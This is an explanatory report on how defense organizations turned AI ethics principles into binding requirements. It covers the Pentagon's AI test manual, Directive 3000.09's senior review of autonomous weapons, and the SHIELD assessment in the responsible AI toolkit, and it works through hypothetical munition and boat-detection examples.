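# How defense organizations turned AI ethics principles into testing and acquisition requirements

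## What are military AI principles, and what would count as putting them into practice?

Military AI principles are short published lists of the qualities that a defense organization says its artificial intelligence must have, such as reliability or human responsibility. The US Department of Defense adopted such a list in 2020, NATO in 2021 and the UK Ministry of Defence in 2022. (The US administration has called its department the Department of War since late 2025; "the Pentagon" here means the department under either name.) A list takes effect, if at all, through the rules, tests and contracts that govern how armed forces buy and use equipment.

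### One principle, followed to its end

*DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (Department of Defense, 2020) describes a "reliable" AI capability as one that has "explicit, well-defined uses" and whose safety, security and effectiveness are subject to testing within those uses for as long as it is in service. A system can't pass or fail this principle as written, because it doesn't specify how to measure those qualities, what score is required or who does the testing.

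Almost five years later, the Pentagon's chief tester supplied some of what was missing with *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024). The manual governs operational tests of AI-enabled systems, in which typical users try the systems in realistic conditions. Every test strategy must "document and demonstrate alignment" with the Pentagon's principles in the context of the system's mission. It must also include measures such as recall, the share of real targets that a model finds, and precision, the share of its detections that are correct.

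Suppose a drone's camera model is tested on 200 vehicles. It labels 190 objects as vehicles, and 180 of them are. Its recall is 180/200, or 90 percent, and its precision is 180/190, or about 95 percent. If the system requires 95 percent recall, the model falls short, and the manual provides for further rounds of training and checking until it reaches that figure.

The manual also guards against a model that does well only on data it has already seen. Developers train the model on one set of data, tune it on another, and share a test set with the testers so that both sides measure the same thing. The testers also keep a separate set that the developers never see. This set must cover both familiar and unfamiliar conditions, and nothing in it may appear in the other sets.

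The manual therefore turns "reliable" into a required score, which an independent tester checks using withheld data. The pass mark comes from whoever wrote the requirement, since the manual doesn't set one. The procedure ends with a report that informs other officials' decisions, so a poor score does not by itself keep a system out of service. The manual also excludes generative AI (such as chatbots) and reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by trial and reward) until test procedures for them mature. In 2026, the Department of War's official list of manuals, *DoW Issuances*, still listed this one with no change recorded.

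### The three lists

The Pentagon's list came from the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers that spent 15 months on it and delivered its recommendations in October 2019. Secretary of Defense Mark Esper adopted the principles in a memorandum dated 21 February 2020, and officials briefed reporters three days later. NATO's defense ministers agreed to the alliance's first AI strategy on 21 October 2021 (NATO 2021), and the published summary sets out six "Principles of Responsible Use". The British list is an annex to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022). The ministry published it on 15 June 2022, after more than 18 months of consultation and joint work with a government data-ethics body. That body's own account is *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (Responsible Technology Adoption Unit 2022).

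| Subject | Pentagon, 2020 | NATO, 2021 | UK, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human responsibility | Responsible: staff use appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for AI | Responsibility and accountability: clear human responsibility applies | Responsibility: people answer for outcomes and have defined means of control |
| Understanding | Traceable: relevant staff understand the technology, and auditors can follow its data and methods | Explainability and traceability: people can understand and review AI applications | Understanding: the relevant people understand systems and outputs, and designers build in the means |
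| Bias | Equitable: the Pentagon takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias | Bias mitigation: developers and users take proactive steps against unintended bias, including in data | Bias and harm mitigation: those responsible reduce the risk of unintended bias and other harms |
| Reliability | Reliable: uses are well defined, with testing across a system's life | Reliability: much the same, with NATO or national certification | Reliability: systems are demonstrably reliable, robust and secure |
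| Governability | Governable: staff can detect unintended behavior and switch systems off | Governability: much the same, with appropriate human-machine interaction | No separate item |
| Law | No separate item | Lawfulness: development and use comply with national and international law | No separate item |
| Effects on people | No separate item | No separate item | Human-centricity: staff assess good and bad effects on people throughout a system's life |

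All three lists cover responsibility, understanding, bias and reliability. Only NATO lists lawfulness as a separate item, but the British ministry treats existing law as the foundation of its principles, and the Pentagon presented its own as an aid to meeting legal commitments. A more important difference is that the British list has no entry for governability. The UK text puts human control under responsibility, and the duty holder (the officer or official who answers for a risky activity) should not accept a system unless satisfied that they have enough control over it. But the five British principles include no explicit promise that staff can switch off a misbehaving system.

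The British list adds human-centricity, which means respecting everyone a system affects. The ministry's explanation allows for military necessity but expressly includes "targets of military action", which neither of the other lists mentions.

The principles also differ on reliability. The Pentagon and NATO commit to testing, while the UK commits to a result, "demonstrably reliable". Read literally, the American wording would permit a system that went through every test and did badly, but the British wording would not. All three lists also use the word "appropriate" (appropriate judgment, appropriate understanding), so somebody has to decide, case by case, how much is enough.

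The organizations that wrote the lists of principles also want to adopt AI quickly. The British ministry wants its approach to "enable – rather than constrain" the use of AI. NATO set up a board to carry out its principles and told it to avoid raising unnecessary barriers to adoption. Quick adoption need not conflict with the principles, since an unreliable weapon is of little use to anyone. Still, the desire for speed is a reason to judge the principles by the instruments that put them into practice rather than by what the organizations intended.

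### Instruments, from weakest to strongest

Published principles are the least binding form of commitment. *Responsible AI*, a web page from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), promises, "We do not develop or deploy AI capabilities unless they are aligned" with the principles, but it doesn't identify anyone who checks. NATO's six principles are "a baseline for Allies", some of whom already had their own lists.

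Guidance adds methods but does not require anyone to use them. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) is a guidebook to developmental testing, which takes place while engineers are still building a system. Christopher Collins, the director responsible for the guidebook, offered it as "a valuable resource", so an engineer can ignore it without breaking a rule.

A voluntary tool goes a little further because it produces a record, such as a completed form or a list of known risks, that a reviewer can inspect later. The Pentagon's responsible AI toolkit is the main American example. Brooks's slides, *The DoD's Approach to Responsible AI & The Responsible AI Toolkit*, describe "gates" between phases of a project as "recommended considerations". In the strict sense, a gate is a decision point that a project may not pass until someone has accepted specified evidence, but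 a project can pass the gates in Brooks's slides without this approval. *The UK's AI Principles*, a British training site, is similarly limited and tells users that it does not replace the ethical risk assessment that the ministry requires.

Mandatory internal policy binds an organization's own staff. Examples include the US Department of Defense's testing manual and the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive that uses "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for good practice. The weakness of internal policy is that the organization that wrote it can also rewrite it or excuse people from it. Under the American manual, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation may approve exceptions for systems on that office's oversight list. A binding rule can also leave important details to nonbinding guidance. The American manual refers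 testers to the toolkit for the specifics of showing alignment with the principles.

A defense organization needs a contract to bind the company that builds a system, because its internal policy does not apply to that company. This matters for AI because the company often holds the evidence testers need. The manual therefore directs testers to work with the program office, the team that manages a system's purchase and upkeep, on contracts that secure access to training data, trained models, training settings and safety documents. Without such terms, testers could be required to evaluate a model they have no right to look inside.

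Statute is the strongest instrument, since only the legislature can change it. The Defense Acquisition University's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)* cites a requirement in Title 10 of the US Code, which governs the armed forces. For the systems the requirement covers, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation must approve plans for live-fire tests, which examine how well a system and its crew would survive an attack. Policy sometimes fills gaps in statute. Where British defense is exempt from safety legislation, for example, the ministry's policy is to achieve results at least as good as the law requires, so far as practicable.

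The ranking is rough. A statute with a generous waiver may constrain a project less than a contract that withholds payment, although the contract covers only one purchase. The type of instrument is a starting point, but judging how much it constrains a project requires reading its text.

### How a military buys a system, and who tests it

Defense acquisition includes design, engineering, testing, deployment, upkeep and disposal as well as purchasing, according to the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress.

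Acquisition begins with a need, for example when crews cannot watch all the video their drones send back. Officials turn the need into a requirement, a statement of what the system has to do, which could include a figure such as 95 percent recall. Money comes through a separate budget process. The program office then signs a contract, the company builds the system, and testers try it out. A senior official, whom the Pentagon calls the milestone decision authority, decides whether the program moves to its next stage. If the program does well, the system is given to units, a step called "fielding."

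AI needs different upkeep from a gun barrel, which wears out in known ways. A model can lose accuracy because the conditions it operates in have changed, and a retrained model may behave differently from the one that passed the tests. The manual therefore requires program managers to set criteria for new tests after fielding.

Until January 2026, the American services identified and validated requirements through a joint process, described by the Congressional Research Service. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* records its replacement on 15 January 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Ends JCIDS in Major Requirements Reform*, each service now takes full responsibility for its own requirements. The service that wants a system will therefore usually choose the number when a principle is turned into a numerical requirement.

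The company and the program's engineers run developmental tests, while separate organizations within the services, such as the Army Test and Evaluation Command, run operational tests. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees these organizations, and the director's office issued the general rules in the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024). The testers' independence becomes a drawback if they join a program late. GAO, the audit office that works for Congress, recommended that the Pentagon require testers to be involved in acquisition strategies. This is especially important for AI, because testers who join after the contract is signed may find that nobody negotiated access to the data they need.

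### Legal review of a new weapon

A separate legal requirement comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which obliges a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The review must consider different circumstances because a weapon that is lawful in open desert may be unlawful in a crowded town. The UK Ministry of Defence reviews all new weapons this way and assesses their use against four principles of the law of armed conflict: necessity, humanity, proportionality, and distinction between military targets and civilians. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Pentagon policy also requires legal reviews.

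A legal review depends on test evidence, since nobody can judge whether a weapon distinguishes soldiers from civilians without knowing how often it confuses them. But the review cannot replace the AI principles, because it covers only weapons and ways of fighting. All three lists of principles also apply to models that do other work, such as sorting personnel files or predicting demand for spare parts.

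### Four questions for every instrument

One test of whether a principle has been put into practice is whether the instrument that applies it is mandatory. Outsiders and commanders who receive the finished system cannot count on engineers having followed voluntary guidance. Such guidance can still do good, and an engineer who reads a guidebook carefully may build a better system than one who fills in a compulsory form without thinking.

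One test is whether a named person or office has to accept or refuse the system. The British duty holder meets this test because they should turn down a system without adequate control. A project leader who grades the project's own compliance fails it if nobody reviews the grade.

One test of whether a principle has been put into practice is whether the decision requires specified evidence. "Appropriate understanding" doesn't specify any, so it can mean a briefing or a month of trials. The American manual does well on this test, with withheld data, required measures and a written account of each model's limits.

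One test of whether a principle has been put into practice is whether failure has a consequence. A project that falls short might have to stop, go back for more work, obtain a waiver (formal permission to proceed without meeting the requirement) or lose its funding. The American manual is weak on this point because it requires testers to report a bad result but leaves the response to others. The British directive is stricter on paper. Staff must take a system out of use if it behaves outside acceptable bounds, and keep it out until officials at the right level have reviewed it.

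## How does the US review of autonomous weapons work?

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's policy on weapons that can select and attack targets without further human input. Senior officials must approve some of these weapons before formal development begins and again before troops receive them. If the officials refuse, the project has to stop.

The Pentagon issued the original directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), more than seven years before Esper adopted the AI principles. According to Michael Horowitz's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), the Pentagon has to review its directives every ten years, and by 2022 the war in Ukraine and advances in AI had added reasons for a rewrite. Horowitz worked in the office that rewrote the directive. The new version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023 and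 binds every part of the Pentagon.

### How the directive classifies weapons

The definitions depend on who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system, once switched on, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." An operator-supervised autonomous weapon can do the same, but its operator can step in and end an attack before it causes unacceptable damage. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected.

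Software in a semi-autonomous weapon may still handle many tasks, such as finding and tracking possible targets, timing the shot and steering the weapon to the target. The operator may also select a "specific target group" instead of a single target. The directive's examples are a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships. A type of target does not count. An operator may therefore pick out a column of six tanks on a screen, but programming the weapon to attack any tank of a certain model would leave the selection to the weapon.

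None of these definitions mentions AI. An old radar-controlled gun can be autonomous, and a missile with a modern image-recognition model can be semi-autonomous.

The same weapon can fit both definitions, because a weapon is autonomous if it *can* select targets but semi-autonomous if its *intended* use is limited to targets a person has picked. Noah Tan's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published in Just Security in July 2026, gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which can carry out a whole attack by themselves, although Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final decision. The directive partly addresses this problem. A weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes can't be exempted from senior review as a semi-autonomous weapon, and commanders need specific approval to use or modify an exempt weapon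 in a way that takes it outside its exemption.

The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles, mines, unguided munitions, or munitions that an operator guides by hand. Horowitz told reporters that other policies already governed cyber systems, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

### What "human judgment" requires

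Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, whether or not it needs senior review, must let its commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), this means that a person must assess the conditions and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously. People often take the requirement to mean that a "human in the loop" must approve each shot, but Horowitz points out that the directive deliberately omits that phrase.

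Horowitz gives the example of a future air-to-air missile used in an area without reliable communications. A commander authorizes the use of force, an operator launches the missile, and the missile then searches for a target with an image-recognition algorithm. Nobody can overrule it after launch. Horowitz still considers this human judgment, because accountable people decided to use force and to use that weapon.

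The standard requires a weapon to complete its attacks within limits of time and area that match the commander's intentions, and otherwise to stop or get more input from the operator. It also requires that trained operators have a display they can readily understand and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The 2012 version required those procedures years before the "governable" principle included a promise that staff could deactivate a misbehaving system.

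However, the directive does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level of human judgment depends on the setting. That is a fair reason, since a gun with seconds to stop a missile requires a different human role from a drone that searches a town for an hour. But the vagueness also leaves officials without a fixed standard for rejecting a design.

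### Which weapons need senior review

An autonomous weapon needs senior review unless an earlier approval covers it or it falls under an exemption. The exempt weapons are:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed bases or crewed ships, vehicles and aircraft against sudden or massed attacks, and that select only materiel (equipment, as opposed to people) as targets;
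- operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, again only against materiel;
- weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel, such as some forms of electronic attack.

Exempt weapons still need testing, legal review and the usual acquisition approvals.

The service that develops a weapon has to submit it for review, so in practice the service is the first to judge whether an exemption applies. The 2023 directive calls for acquisition guidance that requires the service to document this judgment before formal development and again before fielding. The directive also created the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, a staff body that can advise on borderline cases when a service requests it. It gives the group no express power to demand a review of a weapon that a service has classed as exempt.

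An approval covers later versions of a weapon until changes take it substantially outside what the officials approved. Those changes may be to its algorithms, missions, operating environments or targets, or to the countermeasures an enemy is likely to use. This rule is hard to apply to AI algorithms because engineers may retrain a model many times, and the directive does not specify how much a retrained model has to differ before it needs a new review.

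### The two decisions

Three officials must approve the weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-ranking US military officer, take part in both decisions. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

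Formal development starts at Milestone B, the decision to begin detailed engineering, in major programs and after the preliminary design review in others. Research, prototyping and early experiments can go ahead without senior review, as Horowitz stresses. But "fielding" covers any operational use, however the system was purchased, so sending a prototype into combat would count.

The earlier decision matters because a weapon's design limits what its operators can do later. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) uses this point to argue for certification before the Pentagon awards a contract.

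| Subject | What officials verify before formal development | What officials verify before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise it | Demonstrations have shown that equipment, training and doctrine allow it |
| Limits on attacks | The weapon keeps to the intended time and area, or stops or gets operator input | No separate item |
| Risk to non-targets | The design and planned use account for it | No separate item |
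| Failure and interference | The design minimizes the probability and consequences of failure | Safety and security measures are in place, and staff monitor changes in environment, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for tests in realistic conditions, including enemy action | Tests have assessed the weapon in those conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
| Operators | No separate item | Training is adequate, and operators can understand the system and switch its functions on and off |
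| AI principles, if the weapon uses AI | Plans exist to ensure consistency with them | Deployment and use will be consistent with them |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A legal review is complete |

Testing must meet a standard that fits the harm an unintended attack could do, but the table contains no pass marks. Under the directive, minimizing failure means reducing the risk of unintended attacks to "acceptable levels," as judged by the officials, while still meeting the mission's objectives.

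The 2023 directive reprints the Pentagon's five AI principles in full. They have more force there than they would if they were only published online, because officials who can stop a project have to consider them. The check is limited, however, because before development the officials only look for plans to follow the principles, and before fielding they verify that use "will be" consistent with them, which is a prediction. The directive leaves it to the under secretary for research and engineering and the CDAO to write "concrete, testable requirements" for the principles.

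The directive also doesn't define AI, so a program office has some room to argue that its targeting software doesn't qualify as AI. Before the revision, *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also noted that the Pentagon had applied its principles to "AI-enabled autonomous systems" without defining that term anywhere.

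### Waivers, and what changed after 2012

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Any of the four officials who take part in the two decisions can request a waiver. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver and does not require substitute safeguards.

The 2012 version did not allow a waiver of the legal review. The 2023 version drops that restriction, but a separate clause requires the services to carry out legal reviews under other Pentagon rules, and the waiver power does not cover that clause. A waiver can therefore release senior officials from checking that the legal review was done, but the services must still do it.

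The Pentagon also removed a rule about lost communications. The 2012 text required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that they would not start selecting their own targets if the link to the operator failed. A weapon designed to select its own targets in that situation would now have an autonomous mode, so it would presumably need senior review unless another exemption applied.

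Other changes in the 2023 text made the review more demanding by adding checks on geographic limits, risks to non-targets, monitoring after fielding and the speed of reprogramming. But the text also added the exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. The 2012 text required testing to "ensure" that weapons would function as anticipated, while the 2023 text requires it to provide "sufficient confidence" that they will. The newer phrase is more realistic, since no set of trials can guarantee performance in war, but it leaves more to officials' discretion.

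Observers with different views of the policy agreed that the revision was modest. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that it replaced a vague process with a workable procedure, including a flowchart, but added no major new limits on autonomous weapons. In *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, Kahn (2023) found more clarity than substantial change. Human Rights Watch (2023) also saw no radical change and considered this a failing, because it judged the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons.

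### Two weapons, step by step

A loitering munition is a small flying weapon that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. In a hypothetical case, soldiers launch one into an area 10 kilometers square, where it can search for 30 minutes. An image classifier compares each vehicle its camera sees with one model of enemy tank, much as in the example in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. Nobody can recall the munition after launch.

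By comparison, Horowitz explains, a sailor normally controls a ship's gun like the Phalanx directly but can switch it to an automatic mode when more missiles or aircraft approach than a person can track. The US Navy has deployed the Phalanx since 1980.

Both weapons are autonomous under the directive. The munition's operator chooses only a type of tank, so the munition selects the individual targets. In automatic mode, the gun selects which incoming missiles to shoot.

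The gun is exempt from senior review because it defends a crewed ship against a massed attack, fires at materiel and has a sailor who can stop it. No exemption covers the munition, which attacks enemy forces in their own area. Adding a radio link and an abort button would make the munition operator-supervised but would not exempt it. The gun could also lose its exemption if the Navy wanted its automatic mode to fire on people in the water.

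The Army would therefore send a request for the munition to the under secretary for policy. Before formal development, the Army would have to show that the munition stays inside its search area and ends its attack after 30 minutes. The munition's design and the plan for using it would have to account for tractors and ambulances that might be nearby. The Army would also need plans for realistic tests, which might include decoys and jamming, a plan for following the AI principles, and a preliminary legal review.

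Suppose the officials approve, and later trials show that the classifier mistakes 1 in 200 civilian trucks for a tank. That might be tolerable in an empty desert, but in an area with 1,000 trucks it would mean about five false identifications. The directive doesn't specify an acceptable error rate, so the officials would have to weigh the rate against the places where the Army plans to use the munition. If they approved it for the desert and the Army later wanted to use it near towns, the change would probably require a new review.

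The Army could also avoid senior review altogether by making the munition semi-autonomous. The munition would qualify if it had no autonomous mode and a soldier had to pick out a particular tank on a video feed before each attack, even if the airframe, camera and explosive stayed the same.

### What the public knows about the reviews

In 2022, at least nine years after the directive was issued, Horowitz confirmed that no part of the Pentagon had yet triggered the complete review process, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*.

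That number is hard to interpret. The services may have had no weapon that needed the review, since guns like the Phalanx were exempt. They may also have avoided autonomous designs because they wrongly believed the directive banned them, as Horowitz recalls many people inside the Pentagon did. Or they may have classed borderline weapons as semi-autonomous, in which case some weapons did not get a review they should have had.

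Even less is public about the years since the revision. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons when reporters asked over several months whether the Pentagon had approved any autonomous systems. There are no known public totals of weapons reviewed, approved, refused or waived, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials have ever stopped a weapon, which would be the best evidence that the review works. A law for fiscal year 2026 does require notice of any waiver within 30 days, according to *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, a summary in the AGORA database of AI laws.

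US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) emphasizes. Tan observes that there are no public reports of the US military deploying offensive, fully autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon has not directly denied doing so. Tan also argues that, on a natural reading of the directive, the military does not currently authorize such weapons. The directive's text does not go that far, and the officials could have approved one in secret.

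### The dispute over definitions

Tan wants the Pentagon to clarify the directive's definitions, mainly that of "specific target group", without rewriting them. For example, a brigade might send a swarm of drones to attack a particular formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks one by one. If they do, it is also unclear whether a person selected those targets and whether the commander who approved the original attack is responsible for a mistake.

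The directive expressly rules out general classes and types of target, so it excludes broad categories such as "any armored vehicle", though Tan also suggests that this exclusion may not be clear. The scattered formation is a better objection, because the directive does not specify how long a group remains the same group once its members separate.

In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande propose a larger change. They argue that the important decisions are moving from the drone to the software that commands it, which can combine sensor data, assign targets and determine when to strike. Ukraine's Delta system already combines data from drones, satellites and acoustic sensors, although human crews still decide whether to attack. Bondar and Mande would extend the definition of an autonomous weapon to any such software that can select and engage targets without further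 human intervention.

Under the current directive, a program office could keep command software out of senior review in two ways. It could argue that the software is not a weapon system and so falls outside the directive, or that the software only cues and prioritizes targets for an operator, which semi-autonomous weapons may do without that review. Bondar and Mande's definition would rule out the first argument. But they also say it covers any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill", which is much broader than the definition itself. That description could include a planning tool that proposes targets for a person to approve, and three senior officials could not sensibly review every such tool.

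Tan also wants the update to address AI agents that plan and carry out several steps of an operation. Both proposals would therefore have the policy address more software, but they differ over whether its central definition has to change. Writing a year earlier, Horowitz argued instead that the problem was Pentagon staff misreading the policy as a ban or a human-in-the-loop rule, and that the remedy was to explain it better and stop using phrases like "in the loop." Clearer explanation would help with those misreadings, but it would not decide whether command software counts as a weapon.

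### The overdue update

On 5 June 2026, the president ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The order is part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a wider policy on AI in national security. It does not specify changes to the definitions, the exemptions or the officials who decide. The update has to fit a policy of "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" that also requires AI to be reliable and controllable, so the memorandum leaves open whether senior review should become lighter or stricter.

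No updated directive was publicly known by early December 2026, three months after the deadline, so the January 2023 version remains the latest public text. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued an update without releasing or publicizing it.

The organizations that will buy and use these weapons have since changed. In July, *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered the creation of a single portfolio manager for unmanned systems. In December, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) described plans for a new command. If the 2023 directive is still in force, these organizations need the same two approvals or a waiver to field any offensive autonomous weapon.

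## What did the Pentagon's responsible AI toolkit ask of projects?

Before approving an autonomous weapon that uses AI, officials must check for a plan to follow the Pentagon's principles, but Directive 3000.09 does not describe the plan's contents. The responsible AI toolkit offers one way to write it. This website of questions, templates and links to software guides a team from the first idea for an AI system to its retirement. The CDAO's launch notice, *Responsible AI Toolkit* (2023), describes a "voluntary process" that any military AI project can use.

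### From the principles to the toolkit

The toolkit grew out of worksheets from the Defense Innovation Unit, which awards prototype contracts to commercial technology companies. The unit began work in March 2020, weeks after Esper adopted the principles. It released its guidelines on 15 November 2021, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *DIU Issues Step-by-Step Guidelines for Defense Stakeholders to Responsibly Use AI* (2021).

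The Defense Innovation Unit's guidelines include worksheets for planning, development and deployment. During planning, a team defines the task, chooses a measure of success and a baseline, identifies the people affected and considers possible harms. A spokesperson described the guidelines as "highly prescriptive and rooted in action" in VentureBeat's *AI Weekly Defense Department proposes new guidelines for developing AI technologies* (2021). The unit meant them specifically for its own programs, according to the 960th Cyberspace Wing's *Defense Innovation Unit Publishes 'Responsible AI Guidelines'*.

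Policy for the whole Pentagon developed separately. A memorandum of May 2021 set out general tenets, which RSIS (2022), a research school in Singapore, summarized. In June 2022 Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks signed the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway. Brooks lists its six tenets:

- governance that provides continuous oversight;
- justified trust among the troops who use AI, built through training and testing;
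- attention to risk throughout a product's life and acquisition;
- requirements that match operational needs;
- shared understanding with partners at home and abroad;
- a workforce trained in responsible AI.

The Pathway divides this work into 64 "lines of effort". Teams across the Pentagon are responsible for these, and the CDAO coordinates them. The toolkit is meant to collect the results in one place. The CDAO's *RAI Toolkit Executive Summary* lists the toolkit's outside sources, mainly the AI risk framework from the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and an ethics standard from the engineering association IEEE.

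Companies needed help with these outside standards. In 2022, NIST, IEEE and others each had their own, and the Pentagon had not said which ones it accepted, according to the Defense Innovation Unit's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence 2022 in Review*. *A Common Language for Responsible AI*, from Georgetown University's CSET, urged the Pentagon to build on NIST's definitions instead of inventing its own.

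### The SHIELD assessment, followed through one project

The main part of the toolkit is the SHIELD assessment, named for the initials of six activities: set foundations, hone operationalizations, improve and innovate, evaluate, log, and detect. Labels on each question show which principle it serves and who should answer it. They distinguish the person who does a task from the person who gives final approval, so a program manager does not have to answer questions about labeling data.

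A team might want software that marks small boats in photographs from patrol aircraft, so that an analyst can decide which ones need a closer look.

To **set foundations**, the team looks up lessons from similar projects, decides which laws and policies apply, identifies the people the system will affect and defines its intended uses, following the CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*. It also identifies a senior owner for the project's ethical, legal and safety risks. To address the "responsible" principle, the boat team names the squadron's operations officer as this owner and writes that an analyst, never the software, decides whether to send an aircraft. It also limits the software to daylight photographs, because the "reliable" principle calls for well-defined uses.

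**Hone operationalizations.** The team now turns its aims into things it can measure. It writes "statements of concern", short descriptions of a risk or opportunity, each with an estimated impact and likelihood. One of the CDAO's *Examples of Statements of Concern* is that system failures will cause risky downtime, and a possible remedy is a process for restoring an earlier version.

The CDAO also lists questions about data, including whether collectors undersampled some classes. Of the 10,000 boats in the boat team's training photographs, only 300 are wooden. The team therefore writes, "The software will miss wooden fishing boats more often than fiberglass ones." This addresses the "equitable" principle, since people who own wooden boats may be less likely to get help in an emergency. The team also records on a "data card" where the photographs came from, who labeled them and what they lack,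 which addresses the "traceable" principle.

At this point the team also has to decide whether AI suits the job and which errors matter more. An analyst can dismiss a false mark in seconds but may never look at a boat the software missed, so the team prioritizes recall.

**Improve and innovate.** The team collects another 2,000 pictures of wooden boats and retrains the model. It also adds a tool that detects photographs unlike those in the training data, so that the software displays a warning when glare covers the water. The toolkit's guide, the CDAO's *What is Responsible AI (RAI)?*, uses this kind of tool to illustrate the "governable" principle, because it helps a system detect and avoid unintended consequences. The guide notes that such a tool covers only part of the principle, so the boat team still needs a way to switch the software off.

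The CDAO's *RAI Toolkit* includes further questions for teams that buy a model instead of building it. Before signing, the team should determine whether the contract gives the Pentagon access for audits, who is accountable if the product fails in use, and whether both sides have budgeted for monitoring and retraining.

**Evaluate.** Following the CDAO's list of questions, testers examine the components separately and together, and check how deliberate attacks, changes in data and human error affect the system. Later they test it in an operational setting, on the hardware that troops will use. In the test set, the boat software finds 294 of 300 fiberglass boats and 70 of 100 wooden ones. These results are relevant to both the "reliable" and "equitable" principles.

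In the **Log** step, the team updates its documents and creates a procedure for reporting failures and finding their causes. The CDAO also includes a question about whistleblower protection. The boat team again addresses the "traceable" principle by keeping a table that links each model version to its test results, so that an auditor can later find out which version missed a boat.

**Detect.** After deployment, the team watches for declining performance, retrains the model when necessary and plans for its retirement. Each month, analysts on the boat project search 500 randomly chosen photographs in which the software found no boats. If they find more than five boats, the operations officer suspends the software. This rule helps the project meet the "reliable" and "governable" principles.

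By the end, the team has a list of concerns, a risk assessment, cards describing the data and model, test records and plans for incidents. The toolkit also links to more than 70 software tools and other aids. Most are ordinary open-source products that the CDAO does not endorse, and staff need the usual permission to install them.

### The guide to risk

The toolkit's manual for risk assessment, the Defense AI Guide on Risk (DAGR), asks teams to consider social, technological, operational, political, economic and sustainability factors. A team that followed it would consider, for example, what happens if fishing crews learn that the military photographs them every day, as well as whether the boat software works.

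DAGR treats risk as a function of likelihood and consequence, according to Johnson and Hanna's *DAGR, SHIELD, and the DoD Responsible AI Toolkit* (2024). In a simple version, the boat team might score each from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. If failing to detect wooden boats scores 4 for likelihood and 3 for consequence, the risk is 12. If the extra photographs cut the likelihood to 2, the residual risk is 6. Residual risk is what remains once safeguards are in place and working. The scores are judgments, and two careful teams could choose different ones.

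The guide also covers AI systems that depend on one another. If a second program plans patrol routes using only the boats that the image software marks, no aircraft will fly past a missed boat and correct the mistake. The two programs together are then riskier than the image software alone.

A bad score does not stop a project. The CDAO says that DAGR's questions are not "go/no-go criteria", and answering them does not give a team permission to run its software.

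### Gates that each project defines

The toolkit labels some questions as gates, which teams should address before they move to the next stage. A shorter "LITE" version is built around these gates and contains the most critical items. According to the CDAO's guide, the gates are only recommendations, and in some cases projects have to supply their own measures and thresholds.

Whether the boat software passes depends on that choice. It found 364 of 400 boats, a recall of 91 percent. A team using the toolkit as intended could set a threshold of 90 percent for all boats combined or 90 percent for each type of boat. The software would pass the first but fall well short of the second, because it found only 70 percent of the wooden boats.

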